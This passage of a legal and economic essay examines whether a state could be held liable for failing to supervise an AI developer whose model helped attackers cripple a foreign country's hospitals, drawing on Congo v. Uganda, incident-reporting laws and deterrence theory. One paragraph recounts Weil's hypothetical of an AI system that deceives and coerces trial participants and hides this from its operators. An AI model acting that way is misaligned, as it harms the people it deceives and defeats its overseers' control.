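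State B may therefore still have a claim even if the attackers, the developer and State B's own hospitals all contributed to the harm. But if State A hosts, for example, 30 per cent of AI development, State B should not propose on that basis that State A pay 30 per cent, because the Court refused to use that kind of proxy.

The Congo also sued Rwanda, whose army had fought Uganda's in Kisangani, but the Court found it had no jurisdiction. If a third government had directed the attackers, State B could likewise be unable to sue that government. It would then be asking State A to answer for a loss that others did more to cause, and State A would have good reason to blame that government.

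### How an $11 billion claim became $325 million

At the final hearings in April 2021 the Congo claimed about $11.35 billion in compensation, down from almost $13.5 billion in 2016. The Court awarded just under 3 per cent of the final figure.

| Type of damage | Final claim | Award | Share awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| To people | $4,350 million | $225 million | 5% |
| To property | $240 million | $40 million | 17% |
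| To natural resources | $1,044 million | $60 million | 6% |
| To the wider economy | $5,714 million | Nothing | 0% |
| Total | $11,348 million | $325 million | 3% |

To calculate its claim for deaths, the Congo started from a relief organisation's estimate that 3.9 million more people had died during the war than would have died in peacetime. It rounded this up to 4 million, divided by ten out of caution, and took 45 per cent of the result as Uganda's share, which gave 180,000 deaths. Its victim identification forms recorded only 5,440 deaths, mostly without names, and many of the forms listed Rwanda or other groups as responsible. The Court held that the mortality studies could not show which deaths Uganda's conduct had caused. It put the number at 10,000 to 15,000 using other evidence.

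State B would probably use the same kind of study, comparing deaths in its hospitals during the blackout with deaths in a normal week. Its study should be much stronger, because the attack lasted days rather than five years and State B could compare the hospitals that lost power with similar ones that did not. The study would show how many deaths the attack caused, but not how many State A could have prevented.

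#### Lower standards, lower sums

The Court did make some allowance for the difficulty of collecting evidence in a war. It did not require the Congo to name every victim or describe every destroyed building. It applied a lower standard of proof to the amount of compensation than it had applied to Uganda's responsibility, and awarded "global sums" within the range the evidence suggested. But it accepted weaker proof in return for smaller awards, following the practice of an earlier tribunal, the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission.

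The judges did not explain how they had arrived at the sums. Pomson notes, for example, that the judgment does not give the value they put on a life or the number of rape victims they counted. He doubts that the reasoning meets the minimum required for a valid judgment. Uganda also objected. According to Business Focus, a Ugandan news outlet, a ministry there said that the Congo had not proved a single specific injury and that it was unclear where the figure of $325 million came from.

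The Court was less flexible where the Congo should have had records. It awarded nothing for damage to military property, because a government can be expected to know what its army owned, and nothing for the national electricity company, which had close ties to the government. State B's public hospitals would be in the same position and would need inventories, repair bills and patient records, some of which might be on the computers that the attackers disabled.

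The Court rejected the claim for damage to the wider economy, which made up just over half of the total. It left open whether international law ever allows such a claim, but found that the Congo had shown neither a sufficient causal link nor a basis for even a rough estimate. This would be the most worrying part of the judgment for State B if most of its $50 billion were lost national output. State B could avoid some of the problem by adding up the losses of individual businesses, because the effects of a power cut are easier to trace in company accounts than the effects of a long war are in a country's growth rate. Some of those losses would still be too remote, as those of local businesses were in Trail Smelter.

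### What Uganda has paid

The Court ordered Uganda to pay $65 million on 1 September each year from 2022 to 2026, with 6 per cent interest on late payments. It was satisfied that Uganda could afford this, so it did not have to decide whether a poor country should pay less than it owes.

Uganda disputed the judgment but made payments. After the first instalment, its justice minister told Justice Info, a news site that covers war crimes and reparations, that the rest would follow. By mid-2026 Uganda had paid $260 million, according to Justice Info's *Chaos and corruption*. The last instalment was due that September, and public reports do not make clear whether Uganda has paid it.

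Much less has reached the victims. The Congo set up a fund for them, FRIVAO, but the government withheld nearly $27 million of the first $130 million. The fund's first managers paid 108 people between $250 and $1,000 each. Their successors paid about 14,000 people in Kisangani $2,000 each, or roughly $28 million, though some recipients allegedly were not victims. KT Press' *Congo’s $260 Million Uganda Reparations Vanish Into Corruption* (2026) reports that a former justice minister was convicted in connection with the embezzlement of nearly $20 million. In November 2026 the fund's chairman announced $30 million for each of four affected provinces, to be released once communities present specific projects, according to allAfrica's *Le gouvernement alloue 30 millions USD à chacune des quatre provinces concernées* (2026).

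Mismanagement at the fund does not change what the judgment cost Uganda. Uganda disliked the result but paid at least four-fifths of the sum without any enforcement. However, the Court had checked that Uganda could afford the sum, so its payment is weak evidence that State A would pay $50 billion as readily.

### Evidence inside the developer's offices

In the Congo's case against Uganda, the ICJ found the evidence from the Congo's own files mostly insufficient. It relied heavily instead on UN reports and on the Porter Commission, an inquiry that Uganda itself had set up into the looting of Congolese resources. The court gives particular weight to reliable evidence in which a state's own people acknowledge facts unfavourable to it.

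State B would therefore benefit from a public inquiry in State A after the attack, because it can't search the developer's offices or State A's ministries, where the important documents would be. The developer would have the test results and records of its internal debate about releasing the model. It would also have a record of what the attackers typed if they used the model through the company's own service. If they had downloaded the model and run it on their own machines, there might be no such record anywhere.

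The ICJ can ask a state to produce documents but can't force it to. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to hand over naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal. In 2022 the Court repeated that it cannot presume that missing evidence would have supported one side. State A could therefore withhold its file on the model at little legal risk, although the judges might be more willing to draw inferences from whatever other evidence State B could find.

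A state can also seek evidence through national courts. American law lets a party to some foreign and international proceedings ask a US court to order companies to hand over evidence. The Gambia used this law against Facebook for its ICJ case over Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya. In 2021 a judge in Washington ordered the company to provide posts it had deleted and records of its own investigation, but a second judge set part of that order aside because American law protects the privacy of users' communications. State B could try the same against an American developer, but it would probably face a long argument about trade secrets and national security.

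Even if the documents are obtained, they might not explain what the model did. Marques notes that the internal processes of machine-learning systems are often hard to interpret, even for their designers, and that the systems' behaviour can depend on the data and networks they encounter. He concludes that the law should look at effects, causation and foreseeability rather than trying to reconstruct intent. This approach is sensible and suits a due diligence claim, which does not depend on intent. But it makes causation more important, and opacity makes causation hard to prove too, because an expert may be unable to say whether a particular safeguard would have stopped a particular request.

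State B could not count on the Court's own experts to supply the missing evidence either. The ICJ appointed four in the Congo's case, over Uganda's objection that they would relieve the Congo of its burden of proof. According to Pomson, only one of them, who studied the plundered gold, diamonds and other resources, helped the judges significantly. He had physical quantities and market prices to work with. An expert on an AI model would need access to the model, which only the developer or State A could provide.

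### What safety reports and incident reports can prove

Developers now publish safety reports with many of their models, and some governments require them to report serious incidents. State B could use these documents to prove one element of its claim, that State A knew of the danger, without needing access to State A's internal records.

Two laws matter most in 2026:

- The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. Serious incidents include deaths and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
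- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also publish a report when they release a new model.

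New York has passed a similar law, with a 72-hour deadline, that takes effect in 2027. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but those rules are not specific to AI models.

A report to California's emergency office would help State B, because the United States could not defend itself by saying that the federal government never saw it. A report to the AI Office would be harder to use, because the EU is not a state and can't be sued at the ICJ. State B would have to show that the information also reached the government of the member state it was suing, or should have.

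The reports might also be of little use to State B. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. People carried out the attack on State B's hospitals with a model's help, so California might not require a report of a similar attack. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so State B might never learn that one existed.

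Timing also limits the value of incident reports, since they normally follow an incident. If the attack on State B was the first of its kind, no earlier report would prove that State A knew, and the system would mainly help the next victim. Safety reports are better in this respect because they come out with the model or before it. State A would find it very hard to explain away a report stating that a model can break into hospital networks, particularly if the law had required the report.

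But State B can also read a published report. State A would ask why State B's hospitals took no precautions against a publicly documented danger, and would argue that it should pay less. The ideal evidence for State B is a detailed warning that only State A received and that later became public. State B can't count on having such evidence, but it can improve its position by sending State A its own warnings, as Ukraine did with Russia.

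Incident reporting therefore makes knowledge easier to prove, and probably helps future claims more than any change a court is likely to make to the rules on burden of proof. It helps much less with proving causation, because evidence that officials ignored many warnings shows that they were careless, but not whether careful officials would have stopped the attack.

### Years in court and months between models

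The time from filing to the last ruling varies a great deal:

| Case | Filed | Last ruling | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tehran hostages | November 1979 | May 1980 | 6 months |
| Corfu Channel | May 1947 | December 1949 | 2 years 7 months |
| South China Sea | January 2013 | July 2016 | 3 years 6 months |
| Pulp Mills | May 2006 | April 2010 | 4 years |
| Ukraine v. Russia | January 2017 | January 2024 | 7 years |
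| Bosnia v. Serbia | March 1993 | February 2007 | 13 years 11 months |
| Congo v. Uganda | June 1999 | February 2022 | 22 years 8 months |

The fastest case is a poor guide to how long such cases take, because the seizure of the American embassy was public, Iran did not appear in court, and the Court never set an amount of compensation. Corfu Channel is the only one of the first six cases in which the judges calculated compensation, which was for damage to two ships and for deaths and injuries among their crews.

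The Court's slowness was only part of the reason for the delay in the Congo's case. The Court took six and a half years to establish responsibility. The two governments then negotiated over compensation for more than nine years without agreeing. When the Congo returned to the Court in 2015, it said it would need at most four months to set out its claim in writing, but it took more than a year. Both sides later asked the Court to postpone hearings. A better-organised claimant might have finished in half the time, but that would still have been more than a decade.

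AI developers work on a much shorter timescale. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 29 months later, in August 2025, with several lesser models in between. Anthropic released versions of its largest Claude model in May, August and November 2025, and the pace across the industry has not slowed since. At one new version every three months, a developer would release about 16 versions during a case as long as Pulp Mills and 28 during one as long as Ukraine v. Russia.

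By the time of a judgment, the model that did the damage would probably be obsolete, unless people were still running downloaded copies. The ruling could still clarify what supervision requires, as the South China Sea award did for fishing fleets. But the judges would be deciding, perhaps seven years later, which tests a careful regulator would have demanded at the time. Their experts would since have seen many more capable systems. Hindsight could hurt the accused state, because tests that seem obvious by then may not have existed at the time. It could also hurt the injured state, because a risk that once alarmed people may look trivial.

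Delay also destroys evidence. The ICJ said that some 20 years had made the course of the Congolese war harder to establish, and that much of the evidence had been destroyed or become inaccessible. Digital records can disappear much faster. Some developers routinely delete customers' prompts after about 30 days unless their systems have flagged them. In the first week after the attack, State B's most useful step might be to ask State A, in writing, to make the developer keep the model, its test results and its logs. If State A refused, it would have to explain why to any court that later heard the case.

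## What economic theory predicts about deterrence by later claims

A government deciding how closely to supervise an AI developer can expect any judgment against it to come after its ministers have left office. Economists have a standard way to estimate how much such a distant judgment should influence the decision.

Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) applied economic reasoning to crime. According to the University of Michigan Population Studies Center's *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (2015), Becker's theory holds that the cost of a crime to the offender is the probability of getting caught times the severity of the punishment. A $10,000 fine that offenders pay one time in twenty should therefore deter as well as a $1,000 fine that they pay half the time. Becker concluded that rare, severe punishments deter crime more cheaply than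 frequent, light ones. Judgments between states over private harm are rare, but the law has no way of making them severe enough to make up for that.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) models how liability deters accidents. An injurer spends x on care, and the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer who must pay h after every accident faces the same sum, so self-interest leads it to choose that level. A negligence rule, such as due diligence for states, makes the injurer pay only if it took less care than that. It has the same result, because an injurer that takes enough care avoids liability.

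Suppose State A could spend $150 million on testing the model and delaying its release, which would cut the chance of the attack on State B from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The two countries together would gain, because this would prevent an expected loss of $500 million. But State A owes no compensation if it is careful, and has a 2 per cent chance of facing a claim if it is not. It gains from being careful only if it expects a claim to cost it more than $7.5 billion, since 2 per cent of $7.5 billion is $150 million.

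### What State A should expect to pay

What State A can expect to pay after an attack is:

**loss × chance that a claim is heard × chance that it succeeds × share of the loss awarded and paid × discount for delay**

The inputs below are illustrative. The 3 per cent share and the 23 years come from Congo v. Uganda, and the two probabilities are guesses. At a 4 per cent discount rate, a dollar due in 23 years is worth about 41 cents today.

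- With a 10 per cent chance of a hearing and a 30 per cent chance of success, State A should expect to pay $50 billion × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.03 × 0.41, or about $18 million.
- With a certain hearing, a 50 per cent chance of success, a 50 per cent share and a wait of 5 years, it should expect to pay about $10 billion.

State A would spend the $150 million if it faced the higher figure. It would ignore the lower one, which is less than 4 cents for every $100 that State B lost.

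The next table starts from the $18 million and improves one input at a time to its value in the second case.

| Input changed | From | To | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share awarded and paid | 3% | 50% | $304 million |
| Chance of a hearing | 10% | 100% | $183 million |
| Delay | 23 years | 5 years | $37 million |
| Chance of success | 30% | 50% | $30 million |

The share matters most, followed by access to a court. Improving both raises the expected payment to about $3 billion, still well short of $7.5 billion. In this example, State A would take the precautions only if all four improvements were made. If the precautions cost only $50 million, the first two would be enough.

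The 3 per cent is the least reliable input because it compares the award with the Congo's claim rather than its actual loss. If only a fifth of the claim was justified, the award covered about 14 per cent of the loss. The delay might matter less than the table suggests, since a tribunal can add interest from the date of the harm, or more, since politicians may care little about what their successors pay. A discount rate of 10 per cent, for example, would reduce the $18 million to $5 million.

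The chance of a hearing also depends on whether State B wants one. Shavell points out that victims sue for the money they expect to win, not to prevent accidents elsewhere. State B would bear the cost and diplomatic trouble of a case, while every other country that uses State A's models would share the benefit. The formula leaves out harm to State A's reputation and any countermeasures against State A, so $18 million is an estimate of the legal threat alone.

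### Raising awards to make up for failed claims

Economists propose raising damages when injurers often escape liability. If an injurer who causes harm h pays with probability q, Shavell would set damages at h/q, so that the injurer pays h on average. A polluter whom victims can trace half the time should pay twice the harm when traced.

In the pessimistic case, State A has a 3 per cent chance of losing in court (10 per cent times 30 per cent), so it should pay about 33 times the loss, or $1.7 trillion. Offsetting 23 years of delay as well would raise that to $4.1 trillion, more than all but a handful of countries produce in a year.

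Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who never come to court from injurers who cannot pay what they owe. Larger awards can make up for the first problem but not the second. An award to State B large enough to make up for State A's chances of escaping liability would be more than State A could pay.

### Harm beyond anyone's ability to pay

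In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have less incentive to prevent it. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and spend too little on its safety, because it can lose only $100 million.

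AI developers are much richer, but the same reasoning applies to them. A company worth $20 billion would lose the same amount whether it caused a $50 billion disaster or a $5 trillion one. In the magazine Noema, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation on that scale would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even larger. At least one company has faced potential claims of this size. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, cites the bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, which faced at least $40 trillion in potential claims over the painkiller OxyContin.

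A government can tax, so State A could pay much more than its developer, and liability can therefore deter larger harms. But the threat of a claim is still weakest for the disasters that most need preventing. An irreversible catastrophe could cause losses greater than even State A could pay. Beyond that point, the share in the formula falls in proportion as the loss grows, so the expected payment stops rising. Compensation can rebuild a power station, but it cannot bring back a million people, so an award for their deaths would only be a penalty. And if the disaster brought down State B's government or the courts, nobody could bring or hear the claim, and the expected payment would be zero.

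State A also has reason to prevent a worldwide catastrophe because its own people would be among the victims. If it had 5 per cent of the world's wealth and a disaster destroyed $10 trillion of that wealth, spread proportionally across countries, State A would lose $500 billion, far more than any tribunal is likely to order it to pay. It would still take too little care, because 95 per cent of the loss would fall on others, but the prospect of a claim probably adds little to its incentives. That prospect could add much more in a case like State B's, where the whole loss falls abroad.

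### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. Tort law is the national law on compensation for wrongful harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that when a smaller accident reveals a catastrophic risk, courts charge the developer for that risk through punitive damages, which are damages above the victim's actual loss.

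Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

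A forum post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives Weil's general formula for one victim's punitive damages, S:

**S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)**

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, each victim suffers a hundredth of the compensable harm, and EP/EA is 1, which gives $20 million per victim.

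The post defines CT as expected harm but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. If only one such deployment in ten led to an accident, a developer that paid $2 billion after each accident would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make the developer pay for the full risk, courts would have to use the harm expected at the time of deployment, which would make each award ten times larger.

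Larger awards may again exceed what developers can pay. The post describes a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, for which the developer would owe a millionth of the value of extinction. If that value is $10 million for each of 8 billion people, the developer would owe $80 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. Weil's method can let courts hold developers liable for part of a catastrophic risk, but only if the developers can pay the resulting charge.

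Weil acknowledges other obstacles. American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are many times the compensation. In the clinical trial, the award is 200 times the compensation. Someone must also estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate earlier, before the system's failure has revealed anything about it. That's a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

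The most serious objection is that there may be no near misses. If a dangerous system is likely to cause either no harm or a catastrophe, its developer never faces the charge. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely. The measure of how closely an injury is related to the catastrophic risk is meant to prevent this, but courts would find it one of the hardest numbers to estimate. *Litigating Catastrophe*, a California Law Review article, is more sceptical of tort law, arguing that it can make catastrophic risks worse and should sometimes remove liabilities instead of adding them.

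### Why claims between states have no such remedy

Cosmos 954 was a near miss of the kind Weil has in mind. Its fragments fell on wilderness but could have hit a city. No interstate tribunal could have made the Soviet Union pay for the damage a city might have suffered, because the ILC Articles provide for reparation only for injury that occurred.

The law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes defend this restriction on economic grounds in *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law* (2006). They argue that damages should exceed the harm only if wrongdoers often go undetected, and that most breaches by states are easy to detect.

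Their argument leaves out the other ways a state can escape liability. State B would notice the blackout immediately, but State A would still usually avoid paying because no court could hear the claim or causation was too hard to prove. Shavell's reason for raising damages applies no matter how liability is escaped.

The need for states' consent better explains why the remedy doesn't exist. A 1996 draft of the ILC Articles included a category of state crimes, such as aggression and genocide. The United States and many other governments opposed it, and the 2001 text replaced it with a provision for other states to cooperate in ending the most serious breaches. A government that could owe 33 times the loss would also have a strong reason to withdraw its consent to the court's jurisdiction. Larger awards could therefore make a hearing less likely, and the expected payment might not rise.

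State A could adopt Weil's rule in its own courts and let State B's patients sue there. Weil thinks a treaty requiring countries, particularly the United States and China, to enforce each other's tort judgments would do much to address cross-border harm, but doubts it is practical.

### When a state should answer for a private company

Posner and Sykes compare a state with an employer that must pay for accidents caused by its employees. Making the employer liable changes nothing if the employee can pay, the victim can always find and sue the employee, and the employer and employee can divide the cost by contract. But if the employee can't pay, liability gives the employer a reason to supervise. The same reasoning supports making a state responsible where remedies against the wrongdoer are inadequate and the state can supervise the wrongdoer at reasonable cost.

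Private citizens usually fail the second test because a government cannot cheaply watch all of them. Posner and Sykes think this is why international law normally requires only that a state give foreigners fair access to its courts.

The case for state responsibility is stronger for AI developers than for ordinary citizens. AI developers could easily cause more harm than they can pay for, and only a few companies build the most capable models, so a government knows whom to supervise. But it may lack the expertise to do so. Posner and Sykes explain that a homeowner isn't liable for a plumber's accidents partly because the homeowner can't judge the plumber's work. A government without technical staff is in a similar position with an AI laboratory, while one that tests models before their release is much more like an employer. However, judging each government only by the expertise it already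 had would reward governments that avoided acquiring any. The duty to acquire the minimum machinery of government partly prevents this.

Posner and Sykes reason that officials should want to avoid payments for breaches of international law, because money paid abroad can't be spent on projects that win votes at home. But governments don't maximise profit, and voters rarely care about such breaches. Posner and Sykes call it an optimistic conjecture that government agencies respond to liability much as companies do, and they know of no empirical research showing this. They also expect little effect on an authoritarian leader who answers to nobody. The person who decides whether to delay a model may also work for a ministry that never has to make the payments from its own budget.

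#### Whether the developer would end up paying

In the economic theory of employers' liability for their staff, whichever party pays first can often pass the cost to the other. State A could do this through a tax, a fine or a law requiring developers to reimburse it. The $350,000 Canada paid for damage from the Trail smelter probably came from the company in this way.

I would expect a government to pass on a small payment more readily than a large one.

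A developer with $20 billion could not fully reimburse State A for a $25 billion award, and State A might not want to bankrupt a company it considered strategically important. Its own courts might also stop it from charging the company retrospectively. If State A absorbs the cost, the developer's incentives stay the same unless State A also regulates it. It would work better to pass a law, before any accident, making developers responsible for whatever State A had to pay, because they would then take the risk into account when deciding whether to release a model.

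### Liability or regulation

Liability between states is mainly a way of getting State A to regulate. Within State A, lawmakers must decide how much to rely on lawsuits and how much on rules that apply before release. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations: whether private parties know more about the risk than the authorities do, whether they could pay for the harm, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

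The first favours liability for AI, because developers know their models better than officials do, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use that knowledge. Weil adds that regulators can require established precautions but are bad at making companies discover new ones. This matters for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

Ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit both favour regulation, because an AI disaster could bankrupt the developer, and the victims may be unable to trace the harm or may live abroad. Administrative costs could favour either regulation or liability. Liability costs little to run unless there is an accident. But only a few companies would need regulating, and a single case like the Congo's can last 23 years.

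Liability could deter much of the ordinary harm from AI, such as bad advice from a chatbot. It seems inadequate for catastrophic harm, because a developer that couldn't pay the damages would have too little reason to act on its superior knowledge of the risks. Shavell similarly concludes that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that combining liability and regulation is generally best, since regulators lack information and the threat of a lawsuit is diluted.

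Lawfare's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) warned against relying on companies to regulate themselves, and Weil reads it as treating tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil would instead put liability at the centre and use regulation to fill its gaps. The case for this depends heavily on the near-miss damages, which no legal system is known to have adopted for AI.

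*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from tort claims over misuse by their users. The attack on State B's hospitals was such misuse, so the patients might lose their claim against the developer. By Posner and Sykes's reasoning, that would strengthen the case for holding State A responsible, because State A would have removed the victims' other remedy.

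### Liability without fault

Shavell notes that a court needs to observe only the harm under strict liability, whereas under a negligence rule it must also work out how much care was right and how much the injurer took. Strict liability also discourages an injurer from doing too much of a dangerous activity. By contrast, a state judged by due diligence could host ten AI laboratories instead of one and owe nothing, as long as it supervised each properly.

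Under strict liability, State B would not have to prove what State A's officials did. If that raised its chance of success from 30 to 90 per cent, the expected payment would triple, but only to about $55 million. Strict liability would not give State B a court to sue in or make State A pay a larger share.

Strict liability can also weaken the incentive to be careful if the injurer won't pay in full. In the optimistic case, State A expects an attack to cost it about $10 billion. It would spend the $150 million on care under a due diligence rule, because care removes the whole 2 per cent risk of paying. It wouldn't spend the money under strict liability, because it would still have to pay for attacks that happen despite its care, and so would save only 1 per cent of $10 billion, or about $100 million. Shavell found the same pattern for injurers with limited assets. The advantage of due diligence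 shrinks, however, if the court excuses a careless state whenever care would have made no difference.

Many tort scholars favour strict liability for AI companies because opaque systems make negligence hard to prove. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that this ignores the insurance potential victims already have. Wider liability would make companies buy insurance for many of the same losses, and potential victims would be worse off if the extra cost exceeded the gain in safety. The objection is weaker for State B's patients, who can hardly be expected to have insured against a foreign government's neglect.

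### Compulsory insurance

A developer that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of liability cover, 70% of the premium pays for liability that bankruptcy would have cancelled. Shavell (2005) therefore examines laws that require people to have enough assets or insurance before engaging in a risky activity.

Weil would require AI developers to hold insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer that could not find an insurer or raise enough capital of its own could not deploy the model. This would deal with delay better than any court reform, because the developer would pay a premium before release instead of damages years after the harm.

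Insurance encourages care only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones. Shavell shows that insured parties take the right amount of care if the premium depends on what they do, but may become more careless if the insurer can't observe it. An insurer can check whether a company has run a test, but will find it harder to judge whether the test would have caught the danger. The industry's resources are also limited. Insurers have survived hurricanes that cost them more than $50 billion, but they couldn't cover a loss of many trillions, and one flaw in a widely used model could trigger claims from many countries at once.

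### Pooled funds and the nuclear model

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers strict liability, pooled compensation and shared risk as principles for cross-border AI harm. For disasters such as nuclear accidents, private insurers cover losses up to a limit, and the state often has to act as the insurer of last resort beyond it. Tran asks why taxpayers should underwrite private AI companies whose products may not clearly serve the public.

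The nuclear liability conventions combine most of these ideas. The plant operator is liable without fault and must hold insurance, and victims from any member country can bring claims in one designated court. Under rules in force in Western Europe since 2022, the operator must cover at least €700 million. The host state, and then all the member states together, provide public funds that bring the total to €1.5 billion.

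The usual objection is that the money runs out. The €1.5 billion would cover less than 4 per cent of State B's $50 billion. Weil makes a similar criticism of the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 American law that capped the nuclear industry's liability and required it to insure up to the cap. In Weil's view, such a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for reducing catastrophic risk, because the company has no reason to prevent losses above the cap.

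Even a capped fund would provide far better compensation than a claim in court. A 90 per cent chance of receiving the full €1.5 billion after three years would be worth about $1.4 billion to State B today, compared with $18 million from the claim. A fund could also cost less to run. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, and argues that if liability did nothing to reduce risk, insurance would be a better way to compensate people.

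Whether the fund deters harm depends on who pays into it and how much. A developer whose contribution rose with the danger of its models would have a reason to make them safer. If every developer paid the same amount, careless developers would pay nothing more for the extra risk they created.

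## Whether states change their conduct without a judgment

The $18 million that State A might expect to pay includes only what a tribunal could award. State B can also penalise carelessness by protesting, turning other governments against State A, or ceasing to honour some of its own obligations towards State A. If State A expects these responses to harm it, it may supervise its AI developers properly even though no court will ever hear a claim.

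Britain's treatment of its shipyards in the 1860s is probably the best historical evidence that states can change their conduct without a judgment. In 1863 the Laird yard at Birkenhead, which had built the *Alabama*, was building two armoured warships for the Confederacy. Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, protested repeatedly and warned that letting them sail would mean war. The British government detained the ships and then bought them for its own navy. In 1870, two years before the arbitrators ruled on the *Alabama*, Parliament gave ministers wider powers to stop such sales.

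Fear of war explains much of this. Britain also had the world's largest merchant fleet, and would not have wanted neutral shipyards to supply raiders to its enemies in a later war. The rules on neutrality also mattered, because they let Adams hold the British government answerable for the ships a private company was hired to build, when he could otherwise only have asked for a favour.

### What a legal duty adds to a protest

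A binding duty of care would give a harmed state a legal basis to demand that the host state act. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) reports that France, Switzerland and other states think the harmed state could also take countermeasures or go to the UN Security Council if the host state did nothing.

The paper's example is the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in May 2021. The FBI blamed a criminal group called DarkSide. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that the group was based in Russia and the Russian authorities had "some responsibility to deal with this". In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another ransomware gang at the request of the United States, and American officials said that one of those arrested was behind the pipeline attack. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later and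 the cooperation ended.

This looks like a short-lived success for the idea of responsibility, but a weaker one for the law. The United States has said it sees too little state practice to support a general obligation of due diligence, though it also says a state notified of harmful cyber activity on its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. Biden could therefore press Russia without committing his own government to a legal duty. Russia may also have made the arrests to gain something in the talks then under way over Ukraine.

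A duty owed to other states might also help officials at home. An official in State A's technology ministry who wants the power to delay a release could tell the finance ministry that the country is legally exposed without it. The nearest example is a 2019 judgment in which the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court relied mainly on human rights law, but it also cited the no-harm principle, even though no foreign state had made a claim. Because this was a court order, it does not show officials using the duty to persuade their colleagues. The EU and California justify their AI laws mainly by the safety and rights of their own residents, which suggests that the duty to other states has had little influence so far.

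### Reputation

When a government breaks its commitments, other governments may trust it less and demand more in return for the next agreement. *Why Comply* (Jones 2014) lists this risk among the reasons that states obey the ICJ. But those states have a judgment against them, so everyone knows what they are supposed to do.

Without a ruling, other governments have to decide for themselves whether State A was careful. If they can tell, and blame State A only when it was careless, its $150 million of precautions would be worth the money if the damage to its reputation would exceed $7.5 billion, the same threshold as for a claim. If they can't tell and blame State A after any attack, care cuts the risk of blame only from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the damage would have to exceed $15 billion. Fear of a reputation for carelessness is therefore a much better deterrent when someone credible can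 establish who was careless. An independent inquiry might do this nearly as well as a court.

It is also unclear how far a bad reputation spreads. A country that supervises AI badly may still keep its trade agreements and repay its loans, so its partners have little reason to treat it differently outside technology policy. And if a country has the best models, other countries will probably want access to them whatever they think of its regulators.

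### Countermeasures

State B needs no legal justification for responses that are unfriendly but lawful, which lawyers call retorsion. It can recall its ambassador, cancel a summit or stop buying State A's software for its ministries. Many sanctions are also only retorsion because they break no obligation, although the Partnership on AI's staff, writing for Just Security, give sanctions as an example of a countermeasure. State B needs the law of countermeasures to justify an act that would otherwise be unlawful, such as raising tariffs above the level it promised in a trade agreement.

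The ILC Articles attach these conditions:

- State B may act only against the state that committed the breach, and only to make it end the breach or provide reparation. It may not act to punish.
- It must first call on State A to meet its obligations, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake.
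- It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and State B must still respect the inviolability of State A's diplomats.
- State B should choose measures that it can reverse, and must end them once State A complies. It must also suspend them if the breach has stopped and a court that can bind both states is considering the dispute.

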